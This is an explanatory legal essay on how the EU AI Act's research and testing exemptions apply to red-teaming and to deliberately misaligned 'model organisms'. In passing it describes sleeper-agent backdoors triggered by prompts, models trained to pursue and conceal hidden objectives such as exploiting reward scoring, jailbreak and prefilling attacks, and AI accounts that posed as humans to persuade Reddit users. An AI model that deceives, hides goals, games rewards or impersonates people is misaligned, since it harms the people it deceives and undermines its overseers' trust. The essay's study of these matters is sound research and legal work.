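# Research and open-source exemptions in AI law and their effect on red-teaming and deliberately misaligned test models

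## What the researchers do and when the EU AI Act applies to them

Research and open-source exemptions are clauses in AI laws that excuse certain people from the laws' duties. They cover scientists who build AI only to study it, developers who have not yet released anything, and people who give their models away under a free licence. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024, contains a detailed set of these exemptions.

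AI safety researchers have an unusual stake in these clauses because making AI misbehave is part of their work. They attack other people's systems to find flaws. They also train their own models to deceive or hide a goal, to learn how to catch such models. Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that the legislators gave little thought to how AI researchers work. They say that nobody reviewed the Act's impact on academic research and that critics faulted early drafts for having no research exemption.

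### Red-teaming and model organisms

Red-teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail or behave harmfully. The name comes from security exercises in which a red team attacks and a blue team defends, a practice that *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) notes has a long history. Attacks on a chatbot are mostly text. The tester writes prompts meant to get around the model's refusals, or writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model finish it, which is called prefilling. Often a second AI generates the attacks, and it can produce thousands at a time.

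A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a flaw, such as deception or a hidden goal, so that they can study the flaw. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares model organisms to laboratory mice, which medical researchers infect or breed with a disease to try out treatments. Researchers usually create the flaw by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on examples of the flawed behaviour. Because they know which flaw they planted, they can score a detection method by whether it finds that flaw.

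The best-known early case dates from January 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", language models with a backdoor, meaning a harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) recounts that the team measured the behaviour with and without the trigger. This comparison matters because a model that misbehaves all the time has not learned a backdoor. The deceptive behaviour persisted through safety training, a result that *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites in its case studies of AI agents.

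In 2025 Marks and colleagues turned the idea into an auditing game. A red team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit the scoring system meant to reward good answers, and then trained it to conceal this. Four other teams, who did not know the objective, tried to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them succeeded.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI investigator examine them. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 58% of runs with its best tool. Its average across tools was 22% on the hardest group of models.

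The team then released the models, the training data and the investigator. This matters for the law because researchers in this field check results by reusing other people's models. Wang and colleagues took 80 model organisms from one public collection, retrained each by a different method, and compared the two versions. The published originals were damaged, reaching only 46.7% of the unmodified model's level on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. Where retraining restored more of a model's general ability, one common tool for reading a model's internals also got better at recovering the planted behaviour. A detection method's score therefore seems to depend partly on how someone built the test model. Wang and colleagues could test this because the earlier team had put its weights online. A law that made people hesitate to upload such models would take away one of the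 few ways researchers have to catch mistakes in the field.

A project in this field leaves behind much more than a paper:

- Weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or an adapter, a smaller file that alters an existing one. The AuditBench models are built on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 14B, two "open-weight" models, meaning that anyone can download them.
- Code for training, attacking and scoring models.
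- Demos, usually a web page on which visitors can talk to the model.
- Prompts, including attack prompts that worked.
- Transcripts. One of the AuditBench training methods used 6,000 conversations per behaviour, half of them showing the model misbehaving.
- Flaw reports, which a red-teamer sends to the company whose system failed.

### Providers, deployers and the two triggers

The AI Act mostly regulates the supply and use of AI, and its duties fall on people in defined roles. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, defines these roles. A provider is anyone who develops or commissions an AI system or a general-purpose AI model and places it on the market, or puts the system into service, under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their authority, except for personal non-professional use.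 In an example from the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the developer of a CV-screening tool is a provider and a bank that uses the tool is a deployer.

Training a model does not by itself make anyone a provider. One of two further things has to happen.

"Placing on the market" means first supplying a system or general-purpose model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Lawyers disagree about whether a university's free upload counts as commercial activity.

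Putting into service means supplying an AI system for first use to a deployer, or for the provider's own use, for its intended purpose. Wernick and Meding read "own use" as covering systems that a research institution develops for itself. But the definition applies only to systems, so the developer of a general-purpose model on its own becomes a provider only by placing the model on the market.

Much therefore depends on the difference between a model and a system, which the Act defines differently from the way engineers use the words. Under a workable rule of thumb from Wernick and Meding, a model combined with other components, such as a user interface, is a system. A researcher who publishes downloadable weights alongside a chat demo has to classify each separately, because the weights may be only a model while the demo is a system.

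The Act can apply to researchers outside the EU. It covers providers who place systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those providers are based, and it also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output. Wernick and Meding think that offering a download or cloud access could, in principle, be enough to trigger the Act, even for a laboratory in California or Seoul. They also note that the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues, requires compliance with the Act in its research-ethics rules, so some researchers encounter the Act through their publisher before they deal with a regulator.

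### Categories, dates and fines

A provider's duties depend on which category its AI falls into. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from unacceptable to minimal, and the Act imposes few requirements on most minimal-risk systems. General-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, have their own rules. Extra duties apply to the most capable of these models, which the Act labels as carrying "systemic risk".

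In July 2026 an amending act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), moved several of the deadlines. The AI Act now applies as follows.

| Category | Examples | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Harmful manipulation, social scoring, emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025; the new ban on sexual-abuse and intimate imagery, 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
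| High-risk systems | Hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring; safety components of products such as medical devices | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products | €15 million or 3% |
| Systems with transparency duties (Article 50) | Chatbots, generators of synthetic images or text | 2 August 2026, with a delay to 2 December 2026 for marking the output of older generators | €15 million or 3% |
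| General-purpose models, with or without systemic risk | Large language models | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |

The duties for high-risk systems are the heaviest, and they won't apply for at least another year. A provider has to run a risk-management process for as long as the system exists, document its data and design, and show that it is accurate, robust and secure. A model organism would fail the last requirement by design. But whether a system counts as high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends for it, which helps researchers. Wang and colleagues, for instance, trained models with planted clinical biases, including a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. They built the models as targets for auditors and did not intend hospitals to use them.

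The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a blanket clause forbidding high-risk uses will not keep a system out of the high-risk category if the provider's own documentation or examples make such uses feasible and foreseeable. A laboratory would therefore benefit from calling its model a test object wherever it describes the model. Systems on the market before the deadline for the high-risk duties are mostly exempt from them unless someone significantly changes the systems' design.

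For model organisms, the general-purpose category probably matters more, since researchers usually start from a large language model. (Whether fine-tuning somebody else's model makes the researcher the provider of a new one is a separate question.) Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model carries systemic risk, Article 55 also requires its provider to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents, secure the model against theft and tampering, and conduct "adversarial testing" (red-teaming). Article 55 gives outsiders no right to red-team these models.

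Wernick and Meding cite the €35 million maximum fine early on. That sum is large next to a university budget, but it applies only to prohibited practices. For most companies, the limit for such practices is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €1 million risks at most €70,000. Each member state decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, including public universities. The Commission imposes the fines for general-purpose models and must find intent or negligence. The article governing those fines sets no lower ceiling for small firms, so a three-person company that publishes a general-purpose model can face a higher maximum fine than it would for a prohibited practice such as social scoring, although the Commission must keep any fine proportionate.

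### Articles bind, recitals explain

Some of the EU AI Act's most favorable language for researchers is in its recitals, which are not binding. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU regulation in which the legislators give their reasons, as EU law requires. The articles that follow contain the rules. Recitals typically use "should", while articles use "shall". Courts consult a recital when an article is unclear, but they cannot use one to contradict an article or to create an exemption that the articles lack.

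Article 2(1)(c) of the EU AI Act covers foreign providers and deployers if their system's output "is used in the Union". Recital 22, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* prints beside the article, refers instead to output that "is intended to be used in the Union". The recital's wording would help a Canadian company whose output is used in Berlin without its knowledge. The company could ask a court to interpret the article in line with the recital, but it could not be sure of winning, because the article does not include the word "intended".

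The legislators wrote in recital 25 that the Act should respect freedom of science and should not undermine research and development. A researcher can cite this to argue for a generous reading of an exemption, but still has to meet the conditions in the article. Recital 13 of the 2026 amending act mentions red-teaming by name in connection with the new ban on sexual-abuse imagery, but the ban itself does not. The legislators also changed other paragraphs of Article 2 in summer 2026 but left its research, testing and open-source exemptions unchanged.

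### Four projects

The rules are easier to follow with cases in hand. These four are invented, though each resembles work that people do.

In **Project A**, a university laboratory in the EU downloads an open-weight language model and fine-tunes it to deceive its users. The researchers keep the resulting model on their own servers and use it to test methods of detecting deception. They have placed nothing on the market, but they are using something they built, which may count as "putting into service".

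In **Project B**, the same laboratory publishes its paper, uploads the weights to a public repository so that others can repeat the experiment, and sets up a web page where visitors can talk to the deceptive model. People outside the laboratory can now use both a model and a system.

In Project C, an independent researcher with an ordinary customer account probes a company's chatbot and finds a way to make it give dangerous answers. She wants to tell the company, and later the public. She has not supplied AI to anyone, so the Act's duties for providers do not apply to her, though the company's terms of use and the law on hacking might.

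**Project D.** A company has built an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a browser and email. Before release, the company's staff attack the agent to see whether they can trick it into leaking data. They start in a simulated office, then want to test it on real accounts.

### The exemptions in the Act

The following provisions could take a project out of the Act, or lighten its duties.

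| Provision | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Article 2(6), the scientific research exemption | Systems and models that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development |
| Article 2(8), the pre-market testing exemption | Research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service |
| Article 3(63), closing words | Leaves models in use for research, development or prototyping before release out of the definition of a general-purpose model |
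| Article 2(12), open-source exemption for systems | Systems under a free and open-source licence, unless they are prohibited, high-risk or subject to transparency duties |
| Article 53(2), open-source exemption for models | Lifts two documentation duties from openly licensed general-purpose models without systemic risk |
| Article 54(6), open-source exemption for models | Lifts the duty of non-EU providers to appoint a representative in the EU, again unless the model carries systemic risk |
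| Articles 57 and 60, supervised testing | Lets developers try out systems in a regulatory "sandbox" or in real-world conditions, under set safeguards |

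## Models built only for scientific research: Article 2(6)

Article 2(6) is a single sentence that exempts AI systems and models, "including their output", from the AI Act if they were "specifically developed" and put into service for scientific research and development as their "sole purpose". The exemption covers the whole Act, except perhaps the bans in Article 5, so makers of these models do not have to document them, manage their risks or report incidents under the Act. A laboratory does not have to file anything or get approval in advance. It decides for itself whether it qualifies, and may learn that it was wrong only when a regulator disagrees.

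The Act does not define most of these words. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, examines them one at a time. He mainly asks whether the Act covers AI companies' in-house use of their own models, so he has little reason to read the exemption broadly. He reads it narrowly but still thinks that model organisms fit it. Apollo Research published an earlier version of his analysis as *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). Apollo tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, so it has some stake in whether model organisms are exempt.

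### The wording

"Specifically developed" excludes tools that just happen to be useful for research. Pistillo takes the phrase to mean that the system or model was made solely for that purpose. Under recital 25, "any other AI system that may be used" for research remains subject to the Act. Article 2(6) therefore exempts neither a historian who transcribes letters with a commercial chatbot nor the chatbot's developer. A laboratory that trains a model to lie about its goals in order to test a detector has a much stronger claim, because it is hard to think of a product that would need such a model.

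The model's maker must also have put it into service for science. Wernick and Meding conclude that the exemption covers in-house research and direct use by a research collaborator. A laboratory could therefore give its model organism to a team at another university, which would try to find the planted flaw without knowing what it is. Article 2(6) does not mention placing a model on the market, so publishing the weights can end the exemption.

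Article 2(6) applies the phrase "put into service" to "AI systems or AI models", but under the definition that Osborne Clarke reproduces, only a system can be put into service. The legislators may have used the phrase loosely. If they did not, the exemption could never apply to a model on its own, and the word "models" would have no effect.

Pistillo reads "sole" strictly, so that science must be the only purpose of both the training and the use. The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider has in mind according to its instructions, advertising, statements and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply that definition to a different question, but a regulator investigating why a laboratory built a deceptive model would presumably look at the same kinds of documents. A slide deck for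 investors, or a grant application that promises a marketable lie detector, would weaken the laboratory's claim that science was its only purpose.

The words "including their output" matter most to laboratories outside the EU. The Act can apply to a foreign provider if its system's output is used in the EU, so a Californian team might worry about sending transcripts of its model's deceptive answers to colleagues in Paris. If the model qualifies for the exemption, the transcripts do too. The words probably do not cover a new product trained on those transcripts, because that product is a separate system with its own purpose.

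The remaining phrase, "scientific research and development", is the hardest to interpret. Pistillo raises the possibility in a footnote that it refers only to scientific projects more broadly, not to research on AI. But nothing in Article 2(6) excludes AI as a subject of science. It also doesn't seem to matter that a model organism is the thing under study and not an instrument, because laboratory mice and microscopes are both produced for the purpose of research.

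The more serious difficulty comes from recital 25, which distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. Product-oriented work is exempt from the Act only until the resulting system or model is put into service or placed on the market, whereas scientific work stays exempt after the model is in service. Researchers therefore need to know which kind they are doing, but the Act doesn't define either one.

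### Why recital 109 does not widen the exemption

A researcher who finds Article 2(6) too strict might look to recital 109, which is worded more broadly. The recital concerns the duties of providers of general-purpose models, and it excludes "the need for compliance" for people who "develop or use" models for scientific research. It uses "or" where Article 2(6) uses "and", and it omits the article's words "specifically" and "sole". On the recital's wording, a general-purpose model built for commercial purposes could qualify if a scientist used it for research.

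Pistillo thinks this reading conflicts with EU law, because the recital would then depart from the article it accompanies. He cites a line of Court of Justice judgments from *Nilsson and Others* (1998) to *Secab* (2026). A court may still use Recital 109 to help decide what "scientific" means, but not to disregard the word "sole".

Wernick and Meding read recital 109 more favourably, as confirming that the duties for general-purpose models do not extend to people who develop and use such models for science. They think these models have their own research exceptions, separate from Article 2(6). Apart from the recitals, they base this mainly on the closing words of Article 3(63), which exclude models used for research before release.

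This dispute has limited effect on work that stays inside a laboratory, because the developer of a general-purpose model takes on duties only by placing the model on the market. A researcher who keeps a model on her own servers has not done that in any ordinary sense.

Under recital 97, however, a provider who builds its own general-purpose model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. Pistillo relies on this recital to argue that the Act covers companies' internal models. Taken literally, it would also cover a university team that adds a chat window to its deceptive model for its own staff, even if no outsider has seen the model.

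His objection to recital 109 seems to apply here too. The articles define placing on the market as supply in the course of a commercial activity, and giving five doctoral students a chat window is hardly commercial. He would probably answer that recital 97 only clarifies the definition, which the Court allows. But the recital also helps the students, because under it the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights.

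### A comparison with chemicals law

Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, for what "scientific" might mean. Its drafters faced a similar problem. They wanted to control new substances without requiring chemists to register everything they used in the lab, so they exempted scientific research from some of the rules and defined it separately from research that serves a product. The European Chemicals Agency, which administers REACH, has published guidance with examples.

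| | Scientific research under REACH | Product-oriented research under REACH | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Less than one tonne a year, at laboratory scale | Trials in a pilot plant or in full production | A few models on a laboratory's servers, as against a company-wide rollout |
| Controlled conditions | Procedures that limit exposure, such as access for qualified people only and proper disposal of waste | Not part of the definition | Access for named researchers, no connection to outside systems, deletion of weights after the study |
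| Purpose | Experimentation and analysis | Developing a product or substance, or improving its production | Learning how a behaviour arises, as against improving a product or the way a company trains its models |

Pistillo argues that model organisms meet the requirements on scale and control. He points out that Hubinger and colleagues, who proposed this line of research in 2023, described model organisms as "in vitro" demonstrations of dangerous failures, and that the Chemicals Agency gives in vitro diagnostics as an example of laboratory-scale work. The shared term is weak evidence, because the safety researchers were using it as a metaphor, and a metaphor does not make a language model with 70 billion parameters safe to handle. That depends on how the particular laboratory keeps its model. A model organism on a locked-down server would fit the agency's description of controlled conditions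 rather well.

His argument about purpose is stronger. Researchers build model organisms to show that a behaviour can occur or to measure how it responds to treatment, and this does not directly make any product more capable. His examples include the sleeper agents and the auditing game with a hidden objective. They also include experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models on narrowly harmful data to see whether they became misaligned more generally, and one in which a team trained a model to recognise when it was being tested, then tried to suppress the effect by altering the model's internal activity.

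He reaches the same conclusion about models for interpretability research, which studies what computations a trained model performs. OpenAI, for instance, trained models with an architecture like GPT-2's, which was long outdated by then, and forced most of their weights to zero so that the remaining connections would be easier to follow. Nobody would sell such a model because, like many model organisms, it is useful for research but worse than existing products at almost everything else.

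Pistillo has well-founded doubts about both tests. Scientific research is often done on a very large scale. The paper that announced the discovery of the Higgs boson had around 3,000 authors, and the Large Hadron Collider, which produced the data, would fail any test of laboratory scale. A safety team might likewise need to plant a flaw in a very large model, because a small one may not be capable of the deception they want to study. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, doesn't mention scale where it describes scientific research. Apollo Research accepts that the Commission could include very large projects in the exemption.

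It would make sense to drop the size limit and keep the requirement of control. In chemicals law, tonnage is a rough proxy for how many people a substance could reach. For AI, parameter count is a poor proxy, since a small model that anyone can download reaches more people than a huge one in a sealed server room.

The purpose test has a different weakness, because useful science tends to end up in products. Pistillo imagines an AI system that devises a new way of training models, which a company then adopts for its next generation of models. It is unclear whether that research was scientific or product-oriented. Safety research raises the same problem, perhaps more sharply, because safety researchers generally hope that companies will use their results. A study of how a backdoor survives safety training can easily lead to a method for removing it, and Pistillo's own example of product-oriented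 work is a training method that patches vulnerabilities in current AI systems.

Article 2(6) can be read as exempting a model based on its purpose, regardless of how people later use the findings. The text supports this reading because its conditions concern the purpose of the system or model. If later usefulness counted against a project, hardly any applied research would qualify, even though the legislators wrote "research and development".

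The analogy with REACH has limits. The chemicals exemption lifts only some duties, whereas Article 2(6) lifts them all, so a court might want to read the AI exemption more strictly. REACH also has definitions that include a numerical limit, and the drafters of the AI Act could have copied this approach but did not. Pistillo offers the comparison as a starting point and does not say how much weight it should carry.

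### Project A and two harder cases

In the first scenario, Project A, the university laboratory that keeps its deceptive model in-house, starts from a small open-weight model that another university trained for experiments.

The staff run the model through scripts and a simple interface, so they probably have a system, and using it themselves for its intended purpose looks like putting it into service. But they made the deceptive version specifically for this study and use it only for that, and no planned product depends on the results. Article 2(6) therefore exempts the model and its transcripts. Even Wernick and Meding, who think the exemptions fail researchers in many situations, accept that it protects in-house work of this kind.

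The laboratory can strengthen its claim to the exemption with some simple precautions that the Act does not require. It can write down the research question before training starts and keep a list of who has access. If somebody wants the model for another reason, for example if a company offers to pay for a copy to test its own chatbot, the laboratory should reconsider whether the exemption still applies, because science would no longer be the sole purpose. Article 2(6) contains no rule for a purpose that changes halfway through.

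**A general-purpose base.** Now suppose the laboratory starts from Llama 3.3 70B, as Sheshadri and colleagues did for some of their AuditBench models. Meta did not develop Llama solely for science. Does the fine-tuned version still count as "specifically developed" for research?

Pistillo thinks a system that a laboratory builds only for research could be exempt even if the model inside it is not. Article 2(6) applies to "AI systems or AI models", and he suggests that the "or" allows the two to be judged separately. Another chapter of the same legal commentary takes a different view, so the question remains open.

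His reading has a practical argument in its favour. Hardly any university can afford to train a large language model from scratch just to plant a flaw in it. If using a commercial base model ruled out the exemption, Article 2(6) would protect very little of the research on deception in large models, which is where the results matter most. His reading would also leave Meta's duties for Llama unchanged, because it exempts only the model the laboratory itself created.

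The claim weakens as the laboratory contributes less. A team that retrains the weights on thousands of examples of deception has clearly developed something, but a team that only prompts an unmodified model to play a schemer has to argue that the prompt and the surrounding test software together form a separate system. That might well be true of an elaborate simulated office with fake emails and tools, but it is harder to believe of a two-sentence prompt in a chat window.

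If Wernick and Meding are right that general-purpose models have separate research exceptions, the laboratory could not be sure that Article 2(6) applies. It could instead rely on the exclusion in Article 3(63) and on not having placed the model on the market. For a project that stays in-house, the outcome is probably the same.

The most doubtful version is the last, in which an AI company's safety researchers train a model to hide an objective, work out how to detect it, and plan to use the method on the company's next chatbot.

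Article 2(6) has no condition about who does the research, so working for a company does not by itself disqualify researchers. Wernick and Meding note that research units at firms such as Google and Meta do work much like that of universities, and they call such units a borderline case. They cite De Vries, who accepted in 2021 that Google Health's work could sometimes count as scientific, but this is weak support because the legislators finished the text three years later. Wernick and Meding also agree that a very generous reading of the exemption would weaken the duties of companies.

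The Chemicals Agency's guidance on REACH counts the use of a substance in "monitoring and routine quality control" as scientific research if it happens at laboratory scale under controlled conditions. The safety team can use a model organism in a similar way, as a reference sample to check that its detection method works, without ever putting it into the product. By analogy, even fairly routine testing could qualify as scientific research.

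The word "sole" counts against that reading, as does Pistillo's suggestion that product-oriented research includes work to improve a company's training process. Much would depend on what the team set out to do. If it asked a general question, such as whether hidden objectives leave traces in a model's internals, and the company later found the answer useful, the exemption should still apply. If the team built the model organism because it was part of the release plan for the next chatbot, the purpose is at least partly commercial. Many real projects mix the two, and a cautious company lawyer would assume that those fall outside Article 2(6).

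Such a team might try to rely on the pre-market testing exemption, which covers work before a system goes into service. But a model organism's purpose is to be tested, so it arguably goes into service on the first day somebody tests it, unlike an ordinary chatbot, which goes into service after its tests. Recital 97's allowance for internal processes may not help much either, because a check the company runs before every release could be "essential" to the product.

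The research would still be legal without the exemption. A deceptive test model has no high-risk purpose, so the heaviest duties would not apply. The main burden would be the paperwork for general-purpose models, and only if the company counts as having placed one on the market. This would be harder for a start-up with four employees than for a large developer, which already does this paperwork for its products.

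### How secure the exemption is

Wernick and Meding cite the legal scholar Michèle Finck, whose 2025 article on the subject is titled *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption*, for the view that Article 2(6) is precarious in practice. They say researchers cannot easily foresee when a project crosses from science into product development, especially if a private company is a partner. A university and a start-up may begin a joint experiment with different plans for it. The project may then lose the exemption just because the start-up's plans become more definite, without anyone making a decision.

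Other lawyers are less worried. Wernick and Meding quote Alessandro Mantelero's view that the Act is "largely not applicable to research activities". They also quote the Commission's statement that the Act does not apply to AI research, testing and development before an AI is "marketed or put into operation".

The two camps disagree less than it appears. The Commission's assurance applies only until somebody markets the AI or starts to use it, and most of the problems that Finck, Wernick and Meding foresee begin at that point. Both camps can agree that a university may train a deceptive model. They disagree about what happens when the project acquires a commercial partner or the model leaves the university.

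One of two deeper arguments for the relaxed view is that Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom of the sciences, so courts should not apply the Act to research more broadly than its text requires. Wernick and Meding reply that the Act already protects this freedom through its exemptions, which fit AI research badly. Their reply is fair, but Article 13 would still give a court a reason to prefer a wide meaning of "scientific research" if it had to choose between a wide and a narrow one.

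The other argument is that the Act grew out of product safety law, which applies to finished products, and a model organism is not a product. Wernick and Meding answer that the Act also protects fundamental rights, and that it is hard to say when an AI system is finished, because the Act's definition allows for systems that adapt after deployment. This answer is not very convincing for a sealed laboratory model, which affects nobody's rights and which its makers do not intend to turn into a commercial product.

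"Precarious" seems right for joint projects and companies, but too pessimistic for a university that works alone and does not share its models. No court has yet ruled on these questions.

### What could settle the meaning

According to Wernick and Meding, the Commission acknowledged the need for guidelines on applying Articles 2(6) and 2(8) in practice in its November 2025 proposal for what became the 2026 amending act. In January 2026, an EU news page, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026), reported the Commission's plans for guidance that year and stakeholders' requests for more detail on the research exemptions.

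As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published these guidelines. The draft it issued in May covers only the classification of high-risk systems. The recitals of the amending act, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contain deadlines in August and September 2027 for guidance on regulated products and on monitoring systems after their release, but none for guidance on research.

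The guidelines, when they come, may not be written with deceptive language models in mind. Wernick and Meding and the January notice both link the demand for guidelines to medicine, in particular to pre-clinical research and the development of medical products. Some medical examples would still help the AI company's safety team, because a drug company whose laboratory study later feeds into a product has much the same problem. They are less likely to settle whether a fine-tuned copy of Llama is "specifically developed" for research.

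*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, a summary of a 2026 article by Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis in *npj Digital Medicine*, warns that the vagueness of "sole purpose" may open loopholes, while a restrictive interpretation may obstruct legitimate research. These competing risks will make the drafting difficult. The summary suggests more transparency in research with private partners. A safety team could keep a public record of the research question and the company's role, which would take little work and also provide useful evidence of purpose.

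Guidelines would not bind the courts in any case. The European Commission states in its May draft that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A researcher who followed the guidelines could expect the Commission to respect them, and would have a good argument before a national authority. But the Court can rule only if somebody brings a case, and Wernick and Meding object to a system in which clarity depends on "an unfortunate researcher" facing liability first. Like Finck, they want the EU to amend the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation.

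Data protection law could also help, because Recital 159 of the GDPR calls for a broad understanding of scientific research that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. This is far more favourable to company laboratories than anything in REACH. In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the GDPR's articles. Research would have to contribute to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways, aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. It could also serve a commercial interest. The definition is contested, partly over whether building and testing AI should count as scientific research.

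The proposed GDPR definition would not automatically apply to the AI Act, but a court might use it to decide whether a model organism is "scientific". A company's safety team would probably meet the Commission's wording. The team would then have to show that science was its sole purpose, which the GDPR definition does not require.

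## Testing before release: Article 2(8) and its limits

Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model from the AI Act, provided the work comes before anyone places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. The exemption applies whatever the reason for the work, so it covers a red team that attacks an unreleased chatbot out of scientific curiosity or to prepare for a commercial launch. A company whose research also serves its products will struggle to show that science was its sole purpose, but it seldom needs to before it releases the product or starts to use it.

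Article 2(8) also requires the work to comply with other EU law, such as data protection law, and does not exempt "testing in real world conditions".

### How it differs from the scientific research exemption

| | Article 2(6) | Article 2(8) |
|---|---|---|
| What is exempt | A system or model, and its output | Work on a system or model |
| Purpose | Scientific research only | Any, including product development |
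| First use inside the organisation | Exemption continues | Exemption ends, if this counts as putting into service |
| Release on the market | May end the exemption | Ends the exemption |
| Tests outside the laboratory | No express limit | Not exempt |

A university that trains a deceptive model can rely on Article 2(8) while its researchers are building the model, and on Article 2(6) once they use the finished model in their experiments. A company developing a chatbot for sale can rely only on Article 2(8).

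Pistillo points out that Article 2(8) is hardly an exception, because most of the Act's duties would not apply before release anyway. Under Recital 25, the finished product must still comply with the Act. For example, a provider of a high-risk system must document how it designed and tested the system, so a company that kept no records during the exempt period will lack that documentation at release.

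It is also unclear how much of the development process the exemption covers. Pistillo divides the process into planning and experiments, the main training run, and later training that improves the model or makes it safer. He thinks Article 2(8) could cover all of these stages or only some. The word "any" in the article supports the broader reading. Red-teaming is covered on either reading because it is plainly "testing".

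Article 2(8) does not cover attacks on a product that is already on sale, but that does not make them unlawful. The provider's duties already apply by then, and an outsider who has supplied no AI has no such duties and so needs no exemption from them.

### Unreleased general-purpose models

A second exclusion applies to general-purpose models. The definition in Article 3(63) leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". An unreleased language model is therefore not yet a general-purpose model in the legal sense, however capable it is, and the duties to document it or publish a summary of its training data do not yet apply.

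Recital 97 repeats the exclusion but adds that research, development and prototyping must be the model's "sole" purpose. If a developer tests an unreleased model and also has it write some of the company's software, the model would fall outside the recital's version of the exclusion but might fall within the article's. Because the article prevails over the recital, the developer has the better argument that the exclusion applies.

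The lawyer Zhang Ying regards the result as a structural gap. In *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, she argues that the legislators had finished, static models in mind. If the duties to evaluate a model, secure it and report incidents all depend on its release, they may not cover a dangerous model that its developer never intends to release. She expects lawmakers to create a new category of "quasi-provider", whose duties would start during training and testing.

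### Testing outside the laboratory

The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check the system against the Act's requirements. Such a test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service, provided the tester meets all the conditions of Article 57 or Article 60. If the tester does not meet them, the test itself may count as putting the system into service.

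Article 57 covers regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision and according to an agreed plan. The company remains liable for any damage it causes, but if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities may not fine it for breaking the Act. Article 58 leaves the details to the Commission, and Article 59 allows some public-interest projects, such as those in health, to reuse personal data collected for another purpose.

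Sandboxes would suit red-teamers well, but one may not be available yet. Last summer's amending act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives member states until 2 August 2027 to have at least one running. It also allows the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, to open a sandbox for systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. Smaller firms would get priority.

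Outside a sandbox, the route depends on the kind of system.

| System | Route for a real-world test |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as hiring or exam scoring | Article 60 |
| High-risk as part of a product such as a medical device or toy | Article 60, since the 2026 amendments |
| High-risk as part of a car, aircraft or machine | New Article 60a, if the member state has chosen to allow such tests |
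| Not high-risk | No special procedure |

Article 60 is demanding. The company must submit a testing plan to the national authority, which has 30 days to respond; silence counts as approval unless national law rules that out. The company must also register the test, appoint qualified people to oversee it, and finish within six months, with one possible six-month extension. It must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. It must report any serious incident and then fix the problem, pause the test or end it.

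Article 61 also requires informed consent. Testers must tell participants the purpose and duration of the test, and participants may leave at any time without giving a reason. Disclosing the purpose makes some red-teaming less informative. For example, a test of whether a system can manipulate people will give poor results if participants have just read that it may manipulate them.

An experiment on Reddit shows what these rules leave out. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to post more than a thousand comments in a forum whose members invite strangers to change their minds. The accounts posed as people, including a trauma counsellor, and members did not know they were in a study of how persuasive AI can be.

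If a company in the EU repeated the experiment today to test a product, Article 2(8) would not exempt it, because the people and the forum are real. Article 60 would not apply either, because the list of high-risk uses includes influencing how people vote but not persuading strangers about everyday questions. Article 50 would still require the company, as the provider, to make sure people knew they were talking to an AI, which would spoil the experiment.

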